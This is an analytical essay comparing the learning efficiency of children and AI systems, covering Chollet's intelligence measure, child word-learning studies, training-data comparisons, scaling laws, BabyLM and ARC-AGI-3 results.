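Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and listing the knowledge a test requires. For ARC he chose knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth or soon after: that objects persist, that some of them pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. ARC Prize leaves out language because a test in English would disadvantage people who don't speak it and AI systems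 that haven't been trained on large amounts of text.

This makes a test fairer to a system that knows less than people do, but it can't remove what a system already knows. Chollet says nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Taken literally, that could rule out a language model whose training included many similar puzzles. Psychologists also haven't settled exactly what people are born knowing, and it is debatable whether evolution should count as experience.

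The formula doesn't settle how to treat pretraining either. If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, it adds at most 1 to the denominator, because a learner can't start with more than the whole solution. If it counts as experience, it can add far more, because anything the model had to see repeatedly counts each time. The same model could receive different scores depending on when the measurement starts.

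Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, found that changing the programming language can completely change the generalisation difficulty, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. Suppose the shortest program for the missing part of the solution is 1 bit long and the one for the whole solution is 100 bits, for a difficulty of 1/100. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and the difficulty is almost 1. No computer can calculate these lengths in general, or even approximate them within a fixed margin of error.

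The Legg–Hutter score has the same weaknesses. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the underlying computer can change which of two agents scores higher, although they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the computer is simple. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledge that building a practical test from the score "is not straightforward".

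A defender can answer that researchers could agree on one language, and that the mathematics isn't essential. Gurevich himself thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on the mathematics, and he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Researchers can also count attempts and let both learners use everything they know, as in the comparison with a child. This is a usable way to estimate how soon a system will be good at something new, but it can't distinguish a good learner from a well-prepared one, as Chollet wanted to do.

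### Whether puzzles measure more than puzzle-solving

Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant what he thought of Chollet's definition. Valiant asked in reply what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. The same question applies to ARC. Someone can be good at finding the rule behind coloured grids and still struggle to learn Portuguese or carpentry, so the test might measure a special aptitude rather than learning in general.

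In people, puzzles seem to measure something broader than skill at puzzles. Legg and Hutter note that IQ scores, which come partly from abstract puzzles, predict academic performance well. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, such a correlation need not hold for machines. Chollet accepts the burden of proof, since one of his requirements for a good test is evidence that success on it goes with success on a range of real tasks.

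Every ARC task has a new rule, so a system can't pass just by remembering answers. Working out a rule from three examples is learning, though on a small scale. But each task is done in one sitting, so the test doesn't measure whether a learner improves with months of practice or remembers the rule afterwards. A system could solve the grids quickly and still need 10,000 attempts to master a laboratory technique. ARC Prize also chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, which helps expose weaknesses but doesn't give a representative sample of what there is to learn.

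Developers may also be able to train a model to be skilled at puzzles. Sutskever told Patel that researchers, probably without meaning to, take inspiration from well-known tests when choosing what to train a model on. He thinks this could partly explain why models do better on tests than in real work. Keeping test tasks private prevents developers from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. To find out whether a high score reflects general learning ability, researchers would have to give the same systems very different kinds of new work and see whether those that solve the puzzles quickly also learn the other work quickly.

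## How much experience a child needs and how much an AI needs

Children are a useful benchmark only if they learn quickly. In some experiments they learn a word or a rule from a handful of examples, but in others they forget a new word within five minutes or progress more slowly than adults learning the same language.

### Learning a word from one hearing

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) gave 19 three-year-olds one chance to learn that "chromium" meant olive green. Each child's nursery teacher used the word in an ordinary request, such as to fetch the chromium tray and not the red one. The child could do this without noticing the new word, and nobody said there was anything to learn. Seven to ten days later, a research assistant laid out nine colours and asked for the chromium one.

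Nine of the 19 children, or 47%, gave an answer that Carey and Bartlett counted as correct. But so did 35% of a control group who had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd one out. The difference was not statistically significant. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and the figure rose to 63%. Over the whole study, eight children learned nothing about the word, only one learned it fully, and the rest learned part of it, for instance that chromium is a colour, or that olive has a name of its own which they couldn't recall.

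How fast a child learns a colour word also depends on what he already knows. Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice, who worked with 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. They needed 85 trials on average to learn to say "red" when shown red objects, and 52 for "green". Learning to tell the two apart took seven of the children 430 trials on average, and the other four hadn't managed it after 1,000. Yet in the chromium experiment, children who knew only one or two colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more. Children seem to learn their first colour words very slowly and later ones much faster.

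Guessing what a new word refers to is easier than remembering what it means. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, showed two-year-olds sets of familiar and new objects and asked for one by a made-up name, such as "roke". *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping* (Kucker and Samuelson, 2010) reports that the children picked the new object 69% of the time. When asked five minutes later to find the same object among three equally new ones, they did no better than chance. In a shorter version, 12 of 20 children chose correctly at first, but only three of those 12 remembered.

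Children remember new words much better with a little help. Two-year-olds could remember up to four names if the experimenter pointed out the object and named it directly. Kucker and Samuelson let some children handle the new objects for a minute or two beforehand, and 10 of the 13 who then chose correctly still remembered after the delay. With three-year-olds, other experimenters shook the object, repeated its name and had the child say it. Just over 60% remembered the word a month later, compared with about 10% of those who got no such help, according to the review *Remembering New Words*. In *Where's the Advantage?*, adults also soon forgot words that they had worked out by elimination.

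A fair comparison with an AI system requires the learner to keep the new skill, so many of these demonstrations show good guessing more than learning. Everyday vocabulary growth is also less striking when compared with how much a child hears. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* reports that children hear about 17,000 words a day and learn about ten new words every two weeks in the first two years. That is roughly 24,000 words heard for each one learned, although children also learn other things from those words, such as grammar and what the people around them want.

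### Children against adults

Children clearly beat adults in an experiment on cause and effect. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed children and adults a machine that lit up and played music when the right blocks, called "blickets", were on top of it. One group saw that any single blicket was enough, while the other saw that it took two together, which is a less familiar kind of rule.

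Everyone then saw three new blocks, D, E and F. Block D alone failed to start the machine three times, and E alone failed once. The machine started whenever D and F were on it together, and nobody tried F alone. Lucas and colleagues asked which blocks to use to start it. Someone who had learned that it takes two blickets should use D and F together. In the group that had seen the two-blicket rule, 20 of 25 children, most of them four or five years old, included D in their choice. Only 9 of 28 university students did, and most students put a single block on the machine.

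Both age groups did about equally well when one blicket was enough. Lucas and colleagues think that adults have learned from experience to expect a single sufficient cause, so they need more evidence to conclude otherwise. They add that which group learns better depends on what "learning" means. Adults are more often right in familiar situations, while children take in surprising evidence faster. A broadly trained AI system might have the same problem as the adults, because knowledge that speeds up its learning on ordinary tasks can slow its learning on a task that breaks the usual pattern.

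The results for languages are more mixed. In 1978, Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle reported testing the Dutch of English speakers of different ages three times during their first year in the Netherlands. Adults and 12-to-15-year-olds progressed fastest in the first few months. By the end of the year, the 8-to-10-year-olds and 12-to-15-year-olds were the best speakers. The youngest children, aged 3 to 5, scored lowest on every test.

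In a 2018 paper, Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker analysed results from an online English grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays roughly constant until about age 17 and then declines. Because mastering a language takes many years, a learner who wants to reach a native level should begin by the age of 10 to 12.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is a sharp age cut-off for learning a second language. In *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, Vanhove (2013) reanalysed two earlier datasets and found that the predicted age pattern didn't hold up across languages. The number of adult learners who reach a native level also depends on which native speakers they are compared with. In *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?*, the normal range for native speakers on the same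 grammar test was 83 to 100 in a sample that resembled the British population, but 89 to 100 in a better-educated one. An adult learner who scored 85 would fall within the native range only in the first sample.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) doubts that children are especially efficient language learners. He argues that an adult who spends hours every day on a language won't take 18 years to become fluent, and that children do well mostly because they are willing to put in the time and make embarrassing mistakes.

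These studies show that a system could learn in fewer attempts than any adult but more than a child. It could match adults as a learner and still be slower than a four-year-old to accept an unusual causal rule. It might also fall short of people who learned a language as children, although the grammar quiz measured how well people had learned the grammar, not how many attempts they needed. But children and adults differ only modestly in these experiments, so if AI systems need thousands of times as much experience as a child, they also need far more than an adult.

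### Millions of words and trillions of tokens

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour while growing up, or about 200 million words by adulthood. He put the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and called the difference close to a millionfold.

The factor depends heavily on which end of his range is used. It also depends on the estimate for the child, since 17,000 words a day adds up to only about 110 million in 18 years.

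| Training data | Compared with 200 million words | Compared with 110 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 times | 90,000 times |
| 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 times | 900,000 times |
| 200 trillion tokens | 1 million times | 1.8 million times |

The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as much language as Patel's child gets. A token is often only part of a word, but correcting for that would hardly change the comparison. Patel's figure of "close to a million" therefore fits only the largest amounts he mentions.

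Small children can learn from much less experience than an AI needs. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web page by a computer scientist, estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four. That assumes a hundred words a minute for 12 hours a day, which the page calls ludicrously high. At 17,000 words a day, the total is about 25 million, and a four-year-old can already hold a conversation.

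But the model and the child don't end up with the same abilities. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and no 18-year-old can do all of that. Suppose, generously, that 10 trillion tokens taught a model 1,000 adult skills, with an equal share for each. Each skill would have taken 10 billion tokens, or 50 childhoods of language. With 200 trillion tokens, each would have taken 1,000 childhoods. This division is crude, because what a model learns about one subject helps with others, but it shows that breadth could account for much of the gap, though not all of it.

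Patel also compares people and machines on single skills, where breadth can't explain the difference. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data to train self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so his estimate implies roughly 90 million to 900 million hours of driving. A million cars driven for an hour a day would record that much in about three months to two and a half years.

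Patel's other example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations of people operating robots this way, but Patel says their AI systems still can't carry out complex, open-ended physical tasks.

Patel concludes more broadly from this that AI has improved in recent years mainly because developers have used more and better data. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example. His evidence is indirect. Developers of openly released models trail the leaders by only about four months. He thinks they can catch up because they can copy data through a leading model's public interface, whereas they couldn't copy its developer's training methods that way. If he is right, developers have been moving AI towards the fixed expert, making it more skilled without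 making it learn much faster.

### Whether evolution did the pretraining

One common objection is that evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a fair comparison would count that as training. An untrained network, by contrast, starts with random weights.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold what a model learns in pretraining. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. His 3 gigabytes is probably too high. The genome has about three billion letters, and each needs only two bits because there are four kinds, so the total is about 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts it at about 700 megabytes. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would be about 7,000 times as large. Any inborn knowledge of language would also have to suit every language equally,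 because children's genes don't determine whether they grow up speaking Finnish or Swahili.

This is a good argument against evolution having stored a vast body of facts in the genome, but a weaker argument that evolution saved children little experience. A few useful assumptions can take up little space and still make learning much faster. The rules of chess fit on a page, but someone would need to watch many games to work them out. Likewise, a baby who already expects objects to go on existing when out of sight doesn't have to discover it. Nobody has measured how much experience such prior knowledge saves.

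Patel accepts part of this. He suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good "loss functions", the measures of success that guide learning, but that the equivalent of training the weights happens during each person's lifetime.

But researchers haven't found that better way. They have proposed many rules for how brain cells might adjust their connections, but Gwern points out that in artificial networks these rules do no better than the standard training algorithm, and often do worse. He also finds it odd to think that human brains have some special design, since they look so much like enlarged versions of other primates' brains. He lists narrow comparisons in which networks already learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals do. In one, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared what the chicks could recognise with what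 a network learned from the same kind of experience.

Patel's second reply is that even after pretraining, a model needs huge numbers of examples to learn each further skill. This reply depends on how quickly trained systems learn, not on how they started.

The objection explains why a child might need less experience, but it doesn't show that an AI system needs as little. If evolution gave children a head start, a machine without one still learns more slowly. The explanation matters more for predicting the future, because a developer could perhaps build in the same head start.

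### What children see, touch and choose

Another objection is that children learn from much more than words. A two-year-old hears "cup" while looking at a cup, holding it and spilling from it, whereas a text model learns the word only from other text. Patel estimates that including this sensory experience would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, the gap shrinks, and models trained on 10 trillion to 200 trillion tokens use 100 to 2,000 times as much data as a person.

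Some people count the raw signals that reach the brain from the eyes and ears, which can make a child's input look comparable to a model's. Gwern rejects this comparison because most of the signal is redundant. Someone looking at a screen sees almost the same thing from one second to the next. He notes that estimates of the information in an image usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models can learn to handle images well.

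Patel's main answer is that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this input but are just as intelligent in general. He says that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, and that this is still enough. Gwern says, more cautiously, that deaf and blind people often have normal reasoning ability but do worse at language tasks.

The blind and deaf cases suggest that nobody needs every sense to become intelligent. They don't show that sensory experience is unimportant, because blind and deaf children still learn through their other senses. Patel also doesn't estimate how much language deaf people get from signed conversation. The timing of that language may matter as much as the amount. *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* discusses the hypothesis that people must learn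 a first language early, while the brain is still plastic enough. Researchers can't test this on hearing children because nearly all of them hear a language from birth. If the hypothesis is right, only deaf people who had a language early support Patel's argument.

A child also chooses what to learn from. He can ask a question, turn an object over or go back to the part he didn't understand, whereas pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that picks the most informative examples could need far fewer of them. Gwern concedes that this could explain the whole gap but doubts that it does, because what children choose often looks uninformative. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and Gwern's mother told him that he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit to hear the sound effect when the family got its first Mario game.

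If children need so little language mainly because they also see and act, adding pictures or robot data should help AI systems greatly. Gwern says it hasn't so far, and that models trained on both text and images improve with more data at much the same rate as those trained on text alone. This counts against the objection, though present methods may make poor use of images.

### Whether a larger model would need less

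Larger models learn more from each example. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly five trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large as these models. A model that size might learn from as little data as a person does.

Patel tests this idea with a formula from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known by the name of the model it produced, Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to the results:

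*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable, and *A* and *B* are constants. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

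Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Making the model 1% larger then means training it on about 1% less data. The size term falls by 0.34% and the data term rises by 0.28%. At the best division, these two changes cancel out:

0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

So the size term is about 0.82 times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term. In a model with infinitely many parameters, the size term would be zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the total loss any worse. Since the data term is proportional to 1 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>, the amount of data could shrink by this factor:

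1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup> ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about ten. The same calculation works for finite increases in size:

| Size of the model | Reduction in data for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 3.7 times |
| 20 times as large | 4.5 times |
| 100 times as large | 6 times |
| 1,000 times as large | 7.3 times |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times |

A model as large as the brain, by Patel's count, would therefore need less than a quarter of the data. Even an infinitely large model would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to nearly 6,000-fold, and a million-fold gap to nearly 120,000-fold. As Patel says, the result doesn't depend much on the exact exponents. If both were 0.35, the greatest possible reduction would be about sevenfold.

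The limit of 8.5 applies only to a model whose developer has divided the computation between model size and training data in the best way. Many developers train a small model on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. If the size term were three times the data term, an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with about 140 times less data. But the smaller model in this comparison was too small for its training data, so the result is weak evidence of how far the best models could improve.

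A more important limit is that the formula describes one broad kind of model, trained in one way. A different architecture or training method could follow a different curve. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", which leaves open whether a machine could be on it too. Based on the formula, developers are unlikely to reach human efficiency just by enlarging current models.

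It also measures prediction rather than skill. Two readers of Patel's essay objected to this in the comments. One pointed out that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so the test is an unfair way to compare how efficiently they learn. Gwern agrees that people are worse at this, since even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict text better than they do. A person never reaches the loss at which the formula compares models, so we can't use the formula to calculate how much text a model would need to match a person's understanding.

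The other reader argued that a small improvement in loss might greatly improve what a model can do, including how quickly it learns new tasks. The formula doesn't rule this out. A model could pass some threshold and begin to learn from far fewer examples, even if its pretraining had been as inefficient as ever. To find out, one has to test trained models on new tasks.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

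The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits each team to 100 million words of training text, about as much as a child takes in by age nine at Patel's rate. Much of the text is speech, subtitles and children's stories. Another track allows only 10 million words. One kind of test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks".

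In the competition's first round, in 2023, the best models outscored models trained on trillions of words on its tests. Alex Warstadt and his fellow organisers also reported that arranging the text from easy to hard, as a parent or a school might, mostly didn't help. This makes it less likely that children need so little language because adults present it in a helpful order.

The second round, in 2024, drew 31 entries. The best one combined two standard training exercises, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. In a separate track, teams could train on pictures as well as text, but no entry beat the simple models the organisers supplied for comparison. Adding pictures is therefore not an easy way to make a language model learn like a child, at least with the methods tried so far.

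The organisers also found that entries trained with more computation generally did better. One way to use more computation on a fixed amount of text is to go through it repeatedly. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited teams to ten passes through the training text. For a text of 100 million words, that limit allows a billion words in total, five times what Patel's child takes in by adulthood.

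For basic grammar, then, the gap may be closer to a factor of five than to 50,000. Models use the trillions of extra tokens mostly to learn other things, such as law, medicine and programming. Like most nine-year-olds, a model trained on 100 million words can't draft a contract or debug a large program.

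## How quickly trained AI systems learn something new

Whether an AI learns more slowly than a child depends on how many attempts each needs to learn a task that is new to both. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test that measures something very close to this. The best AI score on it rose from under 1% to 99.9% within six months.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games, described in ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move, but nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. She has to find out by playing, then use what she learned on later levels, which combine the rules in harder ways. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

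The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as flowers, so knowledge from school or the internet should help very little. Like Chollet's earlier grid puzzles, the games require only very basic knowledge. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private so that developers can't train on them.

The score for each level compares the AI's moves with the number people need:

level score = (people's moves / AI's moves)<sup>2</sup>

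If people need 10 moves to finish a level and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If it needs 50, it scores 4%. ARC Prize caps the score for a level at 115%, gives nothing for an unfinished level, and counts later levels more heavily. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves on a level as people typically need. A system that needs six times as many moves therefore scores zero, the same as one that needs 10,000 times as many. The fixed expert would fail every game, and so would a system that learns much faster but still exceeds the limit. A low score shows that a system didn't learn within the limit, but not how many more moves it would have needed.

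### How well people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public of various ages, jobs and levels of education at a centre in San Francisco. The paper counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458. In 90-minute sessions, participants tried about nine games each, seeing each game only once. They received a fixed payment of well over $100, plus $5 for every game they finished. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models play such games, says players were supposed to take no more than 20 minutes per game and had to stop after 30.

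ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two people finished each game. But in the results ARC Prize published for all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, players finished the game in only 145 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. In a third game, three of the ten players completed all seven levels and three others never got past the first.

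Some of these players may have given up too soon. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far less than the time allowed, while successful ones lasted a median of 8.1 minutes.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the players who completed it, who can number just two or three on the hardest levels. An AI that scores 100% has therefore matched a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is more than a typical participant could do. The baseline represents the general public rather than children, so it doesn't directly show how an AI compares with a seven-year-old.

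### From under 1% to 99.9%

Sources give three different figures for the best AI score at launch. ARC Prize's announcement gave 0.26% without naming a model, apparently referring to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first version of the paper gave 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In April, ARC Prize made the scoring slightly more lenient. It began comparing AI systems with the median player on each level instead of the second-best, and it raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the new scoring, the revised paper gives 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so the increase doesn't mean that AI had improved.

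All three figures mean that the models learned almost nothing. In a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth one fifteenth of the score. A model that completed only that level in every game, in as many moves as people, would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as a model that did this in one game out of 13 and completed no levels in the others.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 solved five games that no AI had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. It had learned some of the games well but still missed most of the available points.

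In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two "harnesses", the software that runs around a model. The Standard harness is the same for every model and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant preserving the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensing long sessions to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

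Later models show the same pattern. The table combines the figures above with ARC Prize's *Results*. The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
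| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the second harness adds

The Provider Adapter mainly lets the model retain what it has already worked out, and doesn't explain any game to it. This helped Astra more than extra reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% using the Standard harness at maximum effort.

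OpenAI had found something similar with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which, according to ARC Prize's leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

Software can also help a model by telling it how to approach a game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they report a score of 99% for a combination of two Claude models, without any change to the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the public games it is based on are easier than the private ones.

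A harness built around particular games doesn't always help with new ones. Researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The researchers had done much of the learning themselves, since they knew what sort of strategy to build in. ARC Prize therefore excludes such specialised harnesses from its official leaderboard.

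The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats them all alike, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person playing one of these games remembers her thoughts from a minute ago without having to choose what to write down. If a customer would use Astra with these features at work, those features are part of the system whose learning we want to measure.

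### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra, a leading AI system, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. Measured by moves, it learned these games faster than typical successful players.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that an AI might eventually solve the games but would need many more moves than people to explore them. Instead, they found that leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people. The fixed expert would fit the pattern ARC Prize expected, making slow progress but eventually succeeding. Because ARC Prize limits the number of moves, its tests would miss extreme cases of this pattern, but they would still have detected a system that needed two or three times as many moves as people.

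Astra may have led because it was more careful with its moves, not because it was better at learning. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, not for using few moves, so they had little reason to avoid pressing a key just to see what happened.

Astra's learning was also far more expensive than people's. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 to try a game, before bonuses.

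Another possibility is that developers had trained their models on similar games. The paper argues that this happened with ARC Prize's two earlier tests, which use coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' numbering of the colours when it worked on those puzzles, although nobody had given it that numbering.

ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones and from each other. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs. This rules out copying a solution, but a model could still have learned general habits from other games, such as trying each key once before making a plan. People who play video games have presumably learned the same habits. The comparison is still fair, since both learners may use everything they know, but the result applies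 less widely, because a system that learns grid games quickly may be slow to learn other things, such as carpentry.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people might one day look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

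But ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different software. With the same software, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. This correction reduces Astra's lead over its predecessor, but it matters less for whether Astra learns as fast as a person, since people also keep their memories between moves.

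ARC Prize itself raises a more serious objection. Its definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, and ARC-AGI-3 samples a tiny part of that range. The games last a few minutes, have fixed rules and always have a solution, whereas someone who takes over a failing department has to spend months working out what would count as success. An AGI by this definition should match people on the games, but a system that doesn't meet the definition could match them too.

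ARC Prize had presented its tests as a measure of the distance to AGI and is now developing ARC-AGI-4, so it could look as if it is changing its standard. In reply, ARC Prize says it stated at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The paper also describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves.

Other critics object to Astra's unevenness. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, uses the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. That unevenness would disqualify Astra under a definition that requires adult-level performance in every cognitive faculty, no matter how quickly it learned to play games.

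### Learning a language from one book

People also learn from explanations, and a good one can save a lot of practice. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn Kalamang this way. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, so a model can't have learned much of it in pretraining. The models received material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and then had to translate new ones.

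Tanzer and colleagues scored translations between English and Kalamang from 0 to 100 by how closely their letter sequences matched a correct version. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. One person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0, respectively.

The models of 2023 could not fit the whole book into their context windows. In 2024, Google gave all the material to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had a much longer window, and reported that it translated into Kalamang about as well as the person. The model seemed to have learned a language from a textbook within a single session.

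Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book had helped. Almost all of the improvement came from its many translated example sentences, and the grammar explanations added very little. They also got similar results by training a small, conventional translation model on the example sentences.

The models had learned something from a modest number of examples, which counts as quick learning, but they had not used the explanations as a good student would. A person who reads that a language puts its verbs last can immediately apply this to every sentence. A learner that can't do this needs more experience in cases where a rule would have been enough.

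### Learning from material written for the test

CL-bench, a benchmark from February 2026, covers a wider range of material. Shihan Dou and colleagues had experts write 500 long texts containing information that models were unlikely to know, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or the data from an experiment. Each text comes with several tasks that require the new information, 1,899 in total. To solve a task, a model has to satisfy every item on a checklist, which has about 17 items on average.

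Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. It could solve almost none without the texts, so it had learned something from reading them. The models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data rather than apply rules from the text.

Missing a single item on the checklist makes the whole answer wrong, so a model could take in most of a text and still score only 23.7%. If a model satisfied each of 17 items with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, it would solve only about 24% of the tasks. Many people would probably make mistakes too after reading a long manual once.

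The results are also old by the standards of AI. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, before any of the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3. CL-bench is good evidence that the leading models of late 2025 were unreliable at learning from text, but we can't infer from it how Astra would do.

### The same task for children and models

A few experiments have given children and AI models the same unfamiliar problems. In 2024, Eunice Yiu and colleagues tested children aged three to five, adults and several models on simple visual analogies. Each problem showed an object changing, for instance from one toy to two, and the task was to choose the picture in which a different object had changed in the same way. The models could often identify what had changed, such as the number of toys, but were much worse at saying how it had changed and at applying the rule to a new object. The children outperformed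 even the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, at each of these steps.

Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave letter puzzles to children aged seven to nine, adults and language models. If "abc" changes to "abd", for instance, "ijk" should change to "ijl". They then gave them the same kind of puzzle using the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols whose order was shown on the page. Children and adults handled the change easily, but the models did worse. The models had apparently learned to solve such puzzles with the ordinary alphabet without learning a rule they could use elsewhere.

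The third experiment is based on Lucas and colleagues' blicket machine study, in which young children accepted more readily than university students that the machine needed two blickets to turn on. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the problem. The models reliably worked out the rule when one blicket was enough but often failed when two were needed, even with equally good evidence. Their answers were more like adults' than children's.

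The models presumably learned the adults' expectation of a single cause from text that adults wrote. If so, too much knowledge caused this failure, as one might expect of a broadly trained system.

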